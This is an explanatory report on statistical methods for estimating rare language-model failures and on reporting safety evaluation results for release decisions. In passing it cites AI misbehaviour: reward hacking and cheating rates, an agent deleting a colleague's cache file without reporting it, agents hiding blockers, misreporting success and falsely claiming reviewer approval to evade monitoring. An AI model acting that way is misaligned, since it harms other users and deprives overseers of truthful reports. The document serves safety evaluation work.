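OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT traffic can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures still matter because people send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a test of 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of catching it.

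### What a clean test can show

Suppose a model gives n independent responses and none is harmful. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the bound 3/n appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 responses without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator needs about 47,000 responses to support the same claim.

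A published result of zero failures is often weaker evidence than it looks. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example from the anti-scheming experiment. One evaluation found no misgrading by the retrained o4-mini in 2,800 runs, which is compatible with a misgrading rate of about 1 in 930.

The rule also assumes independent trials. If the 30,000 responses are 100 responses to each of 300 prompts, a model that always fails on one prompt in 500 would still pass the test 55% of the time. A judge that misses a tenth of harmful responses raises the bound from 3/n to 3.3/n.

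### Why the effect of an intervention is harder to measure

The effect of an intervention on a rare failure is usually a ratio of two small rates, and the uncertainty in both carries over. If the evaluator counts k₀ failures without the intervention and k₁ with it, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_0}+\frac{1}{k_1}}$$

With ten observed failures, we can estimate a model's failure rate to within a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, with 95% confidence. With ten failures each from the models with and without the intervention, we can estimate the ratio of their failure rates only to within a factor of 2.4, so an intervention that appears to have no effect could have halved the failure rate or doubled it.

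The more an intervention reduces failures, the more responses it takes to measure the rate that remains. If an intervention cuts the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, getting ten failures takes about 100,000 responses from the old model and a million from the new one. An evaluator who stops at 100,000 from each might well see ten failures from the old model and none from the new one. That would be good evidence of an improvement, but with 95% confidence the evaluator could only conclude that the failure rate had fallen by at least 65%.

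Reichherzer and colleagues ran into this problem with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B given extra training in secure coding. The model had to write code that compares two secret tokens, and it failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Neither the original nor the retrained model typically fails in 2,000 responses. This puts an upper bound of 0.15% on each failure rate but doesn't show whether the training helped. Separating the two rates took a few hundred thousand responses.

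### Rare prompts and rare responses

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million makes the model fail every time, or that every prompt carries a one-in-a-million risk. Sampling more responses to the same prompts can reveal a small risk on those prompts, but not a dangerous prompt that is missing from the test.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to three tiny models that always chose the most likely next token, and estimated how often the models would output a particular token. They ran about four billion strings to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs. *Importance sampling*, which favors inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects the estimate for that selection, worked best.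 Extrapolating from the model's internal activations did less well but beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and its estimate is likely to be zero if it can't.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* looks at rare responses to a common prompt. Before testing a new estimation method, the researchers repeatedly asked five models the same 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. The table gives the share of questions that produced at least one harmful response.

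| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each give harmful responses to five questions. The paper reports that with repeated sampling, Llama initially gave harmful responses to fewer questions than Qwen, but the order changed after 1,000 samples per question. A comparison of one model before and after an intervention could also depend on how many responses are sampled.

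Some of the harmful responses may be false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, then with 10,000 draws per question it would flag at least one response on 63% of questions, even for a model that never fails. The actual judge's error rate must have been much lower for Olmo, at most about 2 in 100,000 if the errors were spread evenly across questions, but it could have been higher for models that write differently.

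### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt is too expensive for routine use. The same paper reduces the cost by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often. The evaluator draws k responses from this failure-prone version, has the judge label them, and calculates how likely each harmful one would have been under each version. The estimated failure probability for the original model is

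$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, q(x) is the probability under the failure-prone version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 responses are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator has 100 failures to base it on. Direct sampling would have needed about a million responses to find that many.

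In the experiments, importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and the paper reports that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Each direct estimate used 10,000 responses, so an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is based on a single observed failure, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers also left out questions for which direct sampling had found no failures.

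The estimate is right on average as long as the failure-prone version can produce every response that the original can, but any one estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, each with probability 1 in 10,000. The failure-prone version often fails in the first way but fails in the second only once in a million responses. Nearly every batch of 500 responses will contain only failures of the first kind, and the estimate will be about half the true rate of 0.02%. About one batch in 2,000 will include a failure of the second kind, with a weight of 100, and the estimate will jump to about 20%. An evaluator who runs the method once will almost certainly get the lower figure and see no sign that half the failures are missing.

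Reichherzer and colleagues saw large errors of this kind when models wrote whole functions, because the code could fail in several ways and the failure-prone version didn't always reproduce them all. Reweighting was more accurate on single expressions, which failed in only one way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a difficulty can arise earlier, because setting up importance sampling for a yes-or-no failure requires existing examples of it, and finding those can itself be a rare-event problem.

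Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version, but blend its predictions with the original model's in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, when the compliance rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as the original model's share of the blend increased. The method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling and also beat importance sampling. However, the test only required distinguishing prompts that produced at least one failure in 100,000 tries from prompts that produced none, which is easier than estimating the failure rates. The linear trend is also only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models.

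### Sequential simulation

A different approach is to reach a very severe outcome through a series of less severe ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with a method called RareTrap, which needs only a model's responses and not its internal probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution and score the severity of each response.
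2. Set a threshold that the worst 100 responses reach, so that the chance of reaching it is about one in ten.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts behind those 100 responses. Reject any change that takes the severity back below the threshold, and continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Raise the threshold to the worst tenth of the new set and repeat. Once at least a tenth of a set reaches the target severity, multiply the shares from all the steps.

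One run measured how often Qwen3-14B gets stuck repeating itself, scoring repetition from 0 to 1 with a target of 0.99. The thresholds were 0.382, 0.566 and 0.646, and 41% of the last set reached the target. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400. The run used 3,700 responses. Direct sampling with the same number would have found one or two cases.

These probabilities aren't the rates to expect in deployment, because the prompts are strings of 40 tokens picked at random from a language model's vocabulary and look nothing like ordinary requests. Eshra and colleagues call the results controlled reference measures. They studied only very long and very repetitive responses, which waste computing power but may do no other harm.

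Changing the prompt distribution changed some estimates by up to a factor of about 100, and could reverse a comparison between models. When each model received prompts built from its own vocabulary, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of them and Mistral-7B on 1.9%. On a shared set built with a small Qwen model, Nemotron Nano did so on 0.9% of prompts and Mistral-7B on 9.0%. An evaluator measuring an intervention should therefore keep the prompt distribution fixed.

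RareTrap's estimates agreed with direct sampling in all four cases the researchers checked, and the researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover. The method also needs a graded score, because its thresholds can't lead toward harmful answers that appear suddenly, with no partly harmful answers nearby. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the same multiplication of conditional probabilities to events as rare as one in a billion.

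Liu and colleagues use a related idea within a single response. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, pauses many partly written responses at intervals and groups them using the model's internal activity, which can indicate where a response is heading. It copies responses in sparsely filled groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts their weights. For example, a response with a weight of 0.001 might become four copies with weights of 0.00025. Adding up the weights of the harmful responses at the end gives an estimate that is correct on average for any grouping, although poor grouping makes it noisier. The original model writes every word, so the method doesn't need a failure-prone version.

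For agents, choosing which steps to test can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate the tail average of one fixed workflow.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The methods so far have to produce the failure in some form. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast failures that did not occur in testing. They estimate each test prompt's probability of failure, measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as prompts get rarer, and assume the pattern continues.

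Their method converts each failure probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log(\text{share of prompts above }\psi)=a\psi+b$$

To forecast the failure probability of the worst of n prompts, the evaluator sets the share to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts it back to a probability. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts become ten times rarer. Extending the line reduces it by another third at each step, to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, even though no prompt in the test failed more than about once in 10,000 tries.

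Jones and colleagues tested this on machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Accuracy was lower across all the test sizes they tried, with 72% of forecasts of the worst prompt within a factor of ten and an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside that range must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

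Most of these tests measured the probability of one prewritten harmful sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5. Failure probabilities were probably much higher in that test, which left less room for large errors.

A factor of ten may be precise enough for a warning, but not for measuring most interventions. Jones and colleagues come closest to a comparison when they test whether the forecasts can be used to pick the better of two models for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. Choices based on the forecasts were correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choices were correct 79% of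 the time.

The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model.

### When the shape of the tail is noise

Jones and colleagues assume a particular shape for the tail. An evaluator could try to estimate the shape instead, but Zhou shows how easily this produces false results. The usual approach fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the outcomes above a high threshold:

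$$P(\text{excess}>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets the scale, and the *tail index* ξ measures how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, each tenfold drop in probability adds the same amount of severity. When ξ is 0.9, each tenfold drop far out in the tail multiplies the excess by about eight. When ξ is negative, severity has a maximum.

Zhou wanted to know whether two models with equivalent means and tail averages could still differ in tail index. Before the main runs, he set five gates that a pair of models had to pass:

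1. The confidence interval for the difference in means lies within a small margin.
2. The same is true for the average of the worst tenth, with a wider margin.
3. Each model has at least 500 outcomes above the threshold.
4. The curve fits those outcomes.
5. The estimated index moves by less than 0.05 when the threshold shifts two percentiles either way.

A pair that passed all five still needed non-overlapping confidence intervals and a difference of more than 0.10. None of the six pairs met every requirement.

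Gate 3 catches a false effect in Zhou's pilot, where added noise appeared to have an effect of 0.28 with 2,000 prompts. With 30,000 prompts, the estimate shrank to 0.009. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.26 for the pilot's difference, so the apparent effect was barely larger than one standard error.

Gate 4 catches a different problem. Detoxify's toxicity scores can't exceed 1, so their distribution can't be heavy-tailed. Yet at the 95th percentile, the fitted tail index for the four models was between 0.91 and 1.21, which would indicate an extremely heavy tail, and the curve fitted only one of the four adequately. After the logit transform, the curve fitted all four at the 99th percentile, and the index was between −0.18 and 0.

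Zhou's negative result is less well supported than his warnings. He chose the 99th percentile after seeing which threshold gave a good fit, and 30,000 prompts leave only 300 outcomes above it, fewer than his own gate requires. With so few outcomes, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Only one pair was equivalent in both mean and tail average, and its tail indices differed by 0.095, barely under the limit. The protocol recovered known differences in simulated data but has not yet accepted a real difference between language models. Tail shape may well differ between models, but an evaluator should be suspicious of any difference found with a few thousand prompts.

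### Training models to fail predictably

Assuming a shape avoids having to estimate one, but the forecast then depends on how accurate the assumption is. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones's method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

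They trace some of the forecast error to random noise, which differs between models only in scale. The rest depends on the model. If the tail curves upward from the fitted line, the forecast will be too low, and if it curves downward, the forecast will be too high. The forecast can also be much too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. A model could reduce this error by becoming more dangerous, and in one experiment without a safeguard, the worst probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore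 blocks any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this method reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training the model directly to keep the password secret. In a simple grid world with traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. The typical error therefore shrank by a factor of about eight in the password game and four in the grid world.

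The password result has limited practical use because training also cut the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a leak that rare doesn't need an accurate forecast. A more practical test used a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, which roughly halves the typical error. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 sets of toxic prompts held out from training.

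This kind of training complicates a before-and-after comparison. In one example, the forecast for a small Qwen model was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low before training and within 0.3 orders of magnitude of the true value afterward. If the true worst case had stayed the same, the forecasts would have made it look at least 30 times worse. Ordinary safety training can cause the same problem whenever it changes the shape of the tail, and can also make an unchanged risk look smaller.

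### Comparing two models

Most of these methods measure one model at a time. An evaluator can run any of them on the model with and without the intervention and divide the results, but the comparison is fair only if the intervention doesn't change the method's errors. Extrapolation from the worst prompts is therefore a poor choice for measuring an effect. RareTrap is fairer if both models face the same prompt distribution, but the result applies only to that distribution. Weighted Ensemble is correct on average for each model, so if both are run on the same prompts, the estimated difference between their failure rates is also correct on average.

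With importance sampling, the evaluator can also use one batch of responses for both models. The judge labels each response once, and the evaluator weights it twice, by its probability under the old model and under the new one. Some of the random error then cancels when the two models are compared. But if the failure-prone version rarely produces the kind of failure that remains after the intervention, the new model will look safer than it is.

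ALE, from Reichherzer and colleagues, is the method in this group designed for comparing two models. Like Pernice and Aranguri, they use a series of models in which the failure gets steadily more common. The series starts at the fine-tuned model, passes through the original one and continues to versions that fail often. An automatic scan without labels picks a point in the series where failures are common but the rate hasn't begun to level off. The evaluator labels one batch of responses from that point. In the secure-coding example, the batch had 1,024 responses, of which 124 were failures. The method uses the probabilities of the failed responses to work out how fast the failure rate is changing, then extends that trend back to the original and fine-tuned models.

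The two models are exactly one step apart in the series, so the estimated ratio of their failure rates is simply

$$\frac{\text{original model's rate}}{\text{fine-tuned model's rate}}=e^{s}$$

where s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. The rate in the labeled batch cancels out. The estimated effect therefore depends entirely on the slope, and on the assumption that it stays the same all the way back.

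Of 41 estimates, each using up to about 1,000 labeled responses, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by independent direct sampling. That is impressive for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, but it tests the individual rates, not the ratio between two of them. If two estimates are each off by a factor of three, their ratio could be off by as much as a factor of nine, or exactly right if both err in the same direction.

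ALE requires the full next-token probabilities of both models, which outside evaluators can get only for open models or with the developer's help. It also can't measure the effect of an input filter, because a filter doesn't change the model's probabilities. And because the series moves away from the fine-tuned model, failures that the training suppressed become more common along it, while failures that the training introduced would normally become rarer. To find those new failures, an evaluator would have to amplify the change in the opposite direction or go back to direct sampling.

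## Reporting the effect and deciding whether to accept it

An evaluator may now have a mean effect, a quantile curve, a list of flips, a table of categories and an estimate for failures too rare to appear in the test. Somebody then has to use these results to decide whether to release the model. Developers already publish some of them, but often not in a form that lets an outsider check the decision.

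### What developers and outside testers publish

Anthropic's system cards report harmless rates with margins of error and break down results for long conversations by area of risk, as in the Mythos figures earlier. The summaries are less precise. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations, "with some differences". Either phrase could describe a change of half a percentage point or of five points.

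Anthropic used a finer scale for Claude Opus 5 in conversations about election integrity, counting borderline responses as well as failed ones. It found fewer borderline and failed responses than for Opus 4.8. If both counts fell, the exceedance rate fell at both thresholds. The same summary describes Opus 5's answers as longer and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, which a pass rate could easily fail to show.

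OpenAI often compares a new model with the one before it. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But if both models answered the same requests once each, Sol could have refused anywhere from none to all of the requests that Astra let through. The averages also don't show how dangerous those requests were.

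OpenAI also called GPT-6 Astra a "Pareto improvement", meaning it got better on one measure without getting worse on another. The two measures were handling unsafe requests safely and not refusing harmless ones. Each measure covers many kinds of request, so both could improve even if the model got worse at handling one kind. OpenAI does say the gains extend to high-severity scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on *blocker deception*, in which an agent doesn't mention an obstacle that stopped its work. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling model Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but left out such obstacles more often in two of the tests. Reporting blocker deception separately was a good choice, because an average over all the tests might have hidden this difference.

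The largest public comparison by an outside tester is probably the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It gives each model one headline percentage per benchmark. The percentage for *reward hacking*, or cheating on a task instead of doing it, is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

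*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% for cheating, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest would score about the same. The overall score doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in this way, but Gray Swan also publishes results for each of the 11 environments where the scenarios take place.

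The reward-hacking score also leaves out severity. In one example, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The score counts that run the same as one with a trivial shortcut. For chemical and biological misuse, the main figure is the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt, even though Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

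Severe cases can be reported as a separate rate. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce and reported what are effectively exceedance rates. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work.

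### A one-page report

We propose putting a one-page summary before the detailed results, with the same lines every time. The table below shows this summary for Example B, the invented test of 1,000 prompts in which the average failure probability stayed at 1.1% while ten prompts began failing 90% of the time. We assume the prompts kept their order from least to most harmful. Because the example is invented, we know the failure probabilities exactly, and the 95% intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Intervals from a real test would be wider because the failure probabilities would also have to be estimated.

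| Line of the report | Example B |
|---|---|
| Mean failure probability | 1.1% before and after; change of 0 points (−0.5 to +0.5) |
| Prompts that fail more than 5% of the time | 10% before, 2% after; −8.0 points (−9.9 to −6.4) |
| Prompts that fail more than 15% of the time | 1% before, 2% after; +1.0 point (+0.5 to +1.8) |
| Prompts that fail more than 50% of the time | None before, 1% after; +1.0 point (+0.5 to +1.8) |
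| Quantile effects (a plot in the real report) | 0 up to the 90th percentile, −10 points from the 90th to the 98th, +10 from the 98th to the 99th, +70 above the 99th |
| Flips at the 50% threshold | 10 negative, 0 positive |
| All changes | 80 prompts better by 10 points, 10 worse by 10 points, 10 worse by 70 points |
| Smallest effect the test would probably detect | 0.7 points on the mean; 0.8 points on the share of prompts failing more than half the time |
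| Not measured | Severity of each failure, other wordings of the same requests, long conversations, repeat training runs |

Someone who read only the first line would think the intervention had changed nothing, and someone who saw only the 5% threshold would think it had succeeded.

The line on the smallest detectable effect uses the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection. It is included mainly for reports in which no effect was detected.

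The page also needs a table of categories. Example B doesn't have one, so this table uses Example A, where self-harm failures rose from 1 to 21 out of 100 prompts while the average stayed at 4.11%. The intervals treat the two runs as separate samples because Example A doesn't include the flips for every category.

| Category | Change in failure rate (points) | 95% interval | Smallest rise probably detected | Contribution to the average |
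|---|---|---|---|---|
| General misuse | −0.25 | −0.9 to +0.4 | 1.1 | −0.15 |
| Privacy | −0.20 | −1.3 to +0.9 | 1.7 | −0.05 |
| Medical | 0 | −1.6 to +1.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Self-harm | +20 | +12 to +28 | 8.8 | +0.20 |
| All | 0 | −0.6 to +0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the self-harm change is distinguishable from noise. The fourth column also shows that the test was weak in the category that mattered most, since the evaluator would probably have missed a rise in self-harm failures from 1% to 5%.

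The line on what the test didn't measure is the hardest to write well, because it is easy to fall back on a general disclaimer. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. This is true of every model, so a specific gap, such as "no conversations longer than ten turns", is more useful to a reader.

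### Rules for accepting a change

Besides the report, the developer needs a rule for deciding whether to accept the intervention. Three kinds of rule follow from the methods in earlier sections. The first limits how much each severe category may worsen. The second weights each failure by the harm it does and requires that the total not rise. The third, a dominance rule, requires that no quantile of harm get worse.

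Example D, also invented, helps separate them. It has the same rise in self-harm failures as Example A, from 1 to 21, but much larger improvements elsewhere. General misuse failures fall from 240 to 90 and privacy failures from 100 to 40, while medical failures stay at 70. Total failures fall from 411 to 221.

| Rule | Example A | Example B | Example D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean doesn't rise | Accept | Accept | Accept |
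| Self-harm failures rise by at most 1 point | Reject | Doesn't apply | Reject |
| Weighted harm doesn't rise, with self-harm counting ten times | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| No quantile gets worse | Accept | Reject | Accept |

These verdicts use the point estimates. The dominance rule accepts Example A because it compares only the pooled outcomes, which are identical, and not which prompts produced them. If an evaluator applies the rule within each category, it rejects both A and D, but with yes-or-no outcomes this is the same as setting a category limit of zero.

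Category limits have the opposite weakness, because they can miss severe failures that are spread across categories. If the ten bad prompts in Example B were in ten different topics, no topic's average would move much. The remedy is to treat prompts that fail more than half the time as a severe category with its own limit.

Whether Example D is acceptable depends on how much weight self-harm failures get. The intervention adds 20 self-harm failures and removes 210 others, so it reduces weighted harm if a self-harm failure is less than 10.5 times as bad as another failure. Nobody can measure that ratio precisely, so the report should give the break-even weight and let readers who would use 5 or 50 reach their own verdict.

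Weights can also apply to kinds of user. In Example B, the intervention lowers the chance that a persistent user gets a harmful answer within ten tries by about 5 percentage points. But for an attacker who goes straight to the worst 1% of prompts, it raises the chance of success on a single try from 20% to 90%. If each success does the same harm, one such attacker for every 14 persistent users cancels the benefit. If the attackers also try ten times, their chance rises only from 89% to nearly 100%, so it takes about one attacker for every two persistent users to cancel the benefit.

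It is sensible to apply the category limits first, then use the weighted total to judge whatever passes them. Limits are for harms that people won't accept in exchange for gains elsewhere. For example, no improvement on privacy, however large, should justify a worse response to someone who is suicidal. But rejecting Example D outright would keep 190 failures that the new model avoids, so the developer should usually try to fix the self-harm problem and keep the other changes.

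The limit on how much the failure rate may rise also determines how many prompts the test needs, because a model passes a non-inferiority test only if the whole confidence interval for the increase is below the limit. With 100 self-harm prompts and a failure rate that stays at 1%, a one-sided 95% interval still extends to an increase of about 2.3 points, so an unchanged model would usually fail a one-point limit. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes roughly 1,200 prompts per model.

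### An example from biosecurity

Outside testers found a problem of this kind shortly before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off, so refusals depended only on the model's own training. This variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test, and it released the model on November 17.

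The problem was clear without a weighted average, and the finding led to a fix before release. But the variants with full production safeguards refused these requests throughout. The early version would therefore have met a limit set on the finished product but not one set on the model alone. A developer has good reason to set both, because otherwise the classifiers are the only protection, and anyone who gets past them reaches a model that rarely refuses. The developer has to state in advance which configuration each limit covers.

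### Who sets the limits and weights

Statistics can't determine the one-point limit or the tenfold weight. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should become stricter as the possible failures become more severe and harder to reverse. That seems right, but it doesn't set a specific threshold. He says alignment researchers can't calculate whether an AI system meets a target like aviation's, which is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, because they lack base rates and well-defined failure modes. He would also presume any catastrophic failure rate above zero unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Sampling alone can't satisfy that release rule, since even 30,000 responses without a catastrophic failure only put the rate below about 1 in 10,000.

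The developer usually makes these judgments now, and it has a reason to be lenient because a delay hurts its business. Clinicians are better able to judge how much damage a bad answer about self-harm does. Governments could reasonably set the limits for answers about weapons, since most of the potential victims aren't the developer's customers. At a minimum, the developer should publish its limits, and the weight it will give to each change in behavior, before the test. Then, if it releases a model that breaks a limit, readers can see that it made an exception and ask why.

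### Objections

More numbers give a developer more chances to pick a flattering one. With 20 categories and four severity thresholds, an intervention that does nothing would still produce about two significant improvements by chance. A fixed page helps because every result appears on it, favorable or not. Navaie similarly proposes a code for safety research under which researchers would choose their main outcomes beforehand and report failures and null results alongside successes. In a pilot, he assessed ten alignment papers himself, and only one met his standard for complete reporting.

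A developer could still try several judges or sets of prompts before writing the plan, without outsiders knowing. It could do the same before reporting an average, so this is mostly an argument for outside testing. Outside testers can still have financial ties to developers. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but according to Faisal it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

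Noise is a more serious problem. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5's average cheating rate covers a more than sixfold range, and estimates for the worst 1% will often be less precise. But noise matters less when the developer has to pass a non-inferiority test, because a wide interval fails it. Some tail results are also clear with modest samples. In Example B, ten prompts crossed the 50% threshold in one direction and none in the other (p = 0.002).

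The objection still holds for the rarest failures, and OpenAI recommends attacks by human testers and targeted analysis for such risks. A report can include the findings, but they can't provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

Executives can make a yes-or-no release decision without a single score, because a rule can turn several numbers into one verdict, as the examples do. A single score hides the choice of weights that produced it. For instance, Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of *indirect prompt injection* (hidden instructions in material that an agent reads), but they cheat more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their overall rank would depend on how heavily cheating is weighted relative to resistance to attack.

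The executives are right that few people will read everything. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the assessment of catastrophic risks begins on page 71. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the later card section by section in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and even he tries to skip the parts that look as expected. This is a reason to keep the report to a page and put any broken limit at the top.

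Publishing a category rate reveals much less to attackers about a model's weak spots than publishing a working prompt, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. Determined attackers also don't need much help. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 1,179 of 4,508 participants got past a model's safeguards at least once, with 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts. SecureBio published its finding two weeks after the release, when OpenAI had already supplied the updated variant.

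The worry is justified when the weakness is dangerous, specific and still unfixed, especially if the model's weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies. In such cases the developer should withhold the details and disclose that it has done so. Navaie's code would require the developer to list what is missing, explain why, give suitable outsiders a way to get access, and state a condition for reconsidering.

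The strongest objection is that developers will train to whatever tail measure the report contains. In Example B, a developer could lower the failure rate on the ten worst prompts from 90% to 49%. The share of prompts above the 50% threshold would return to zero, although those ten would still fail about half the time. The quantile plot would show this, but it wouldn't reveal training on the test prompts. Private prompts help until the developer has had enough feedback to infer what they contain. SecureBio's second result has this limitation, because OpenAI knew by then which task the model had failed. It is good news that the model refused every request on that task, but new requests of the same kind, written after the repair, would provide stronger evidence.
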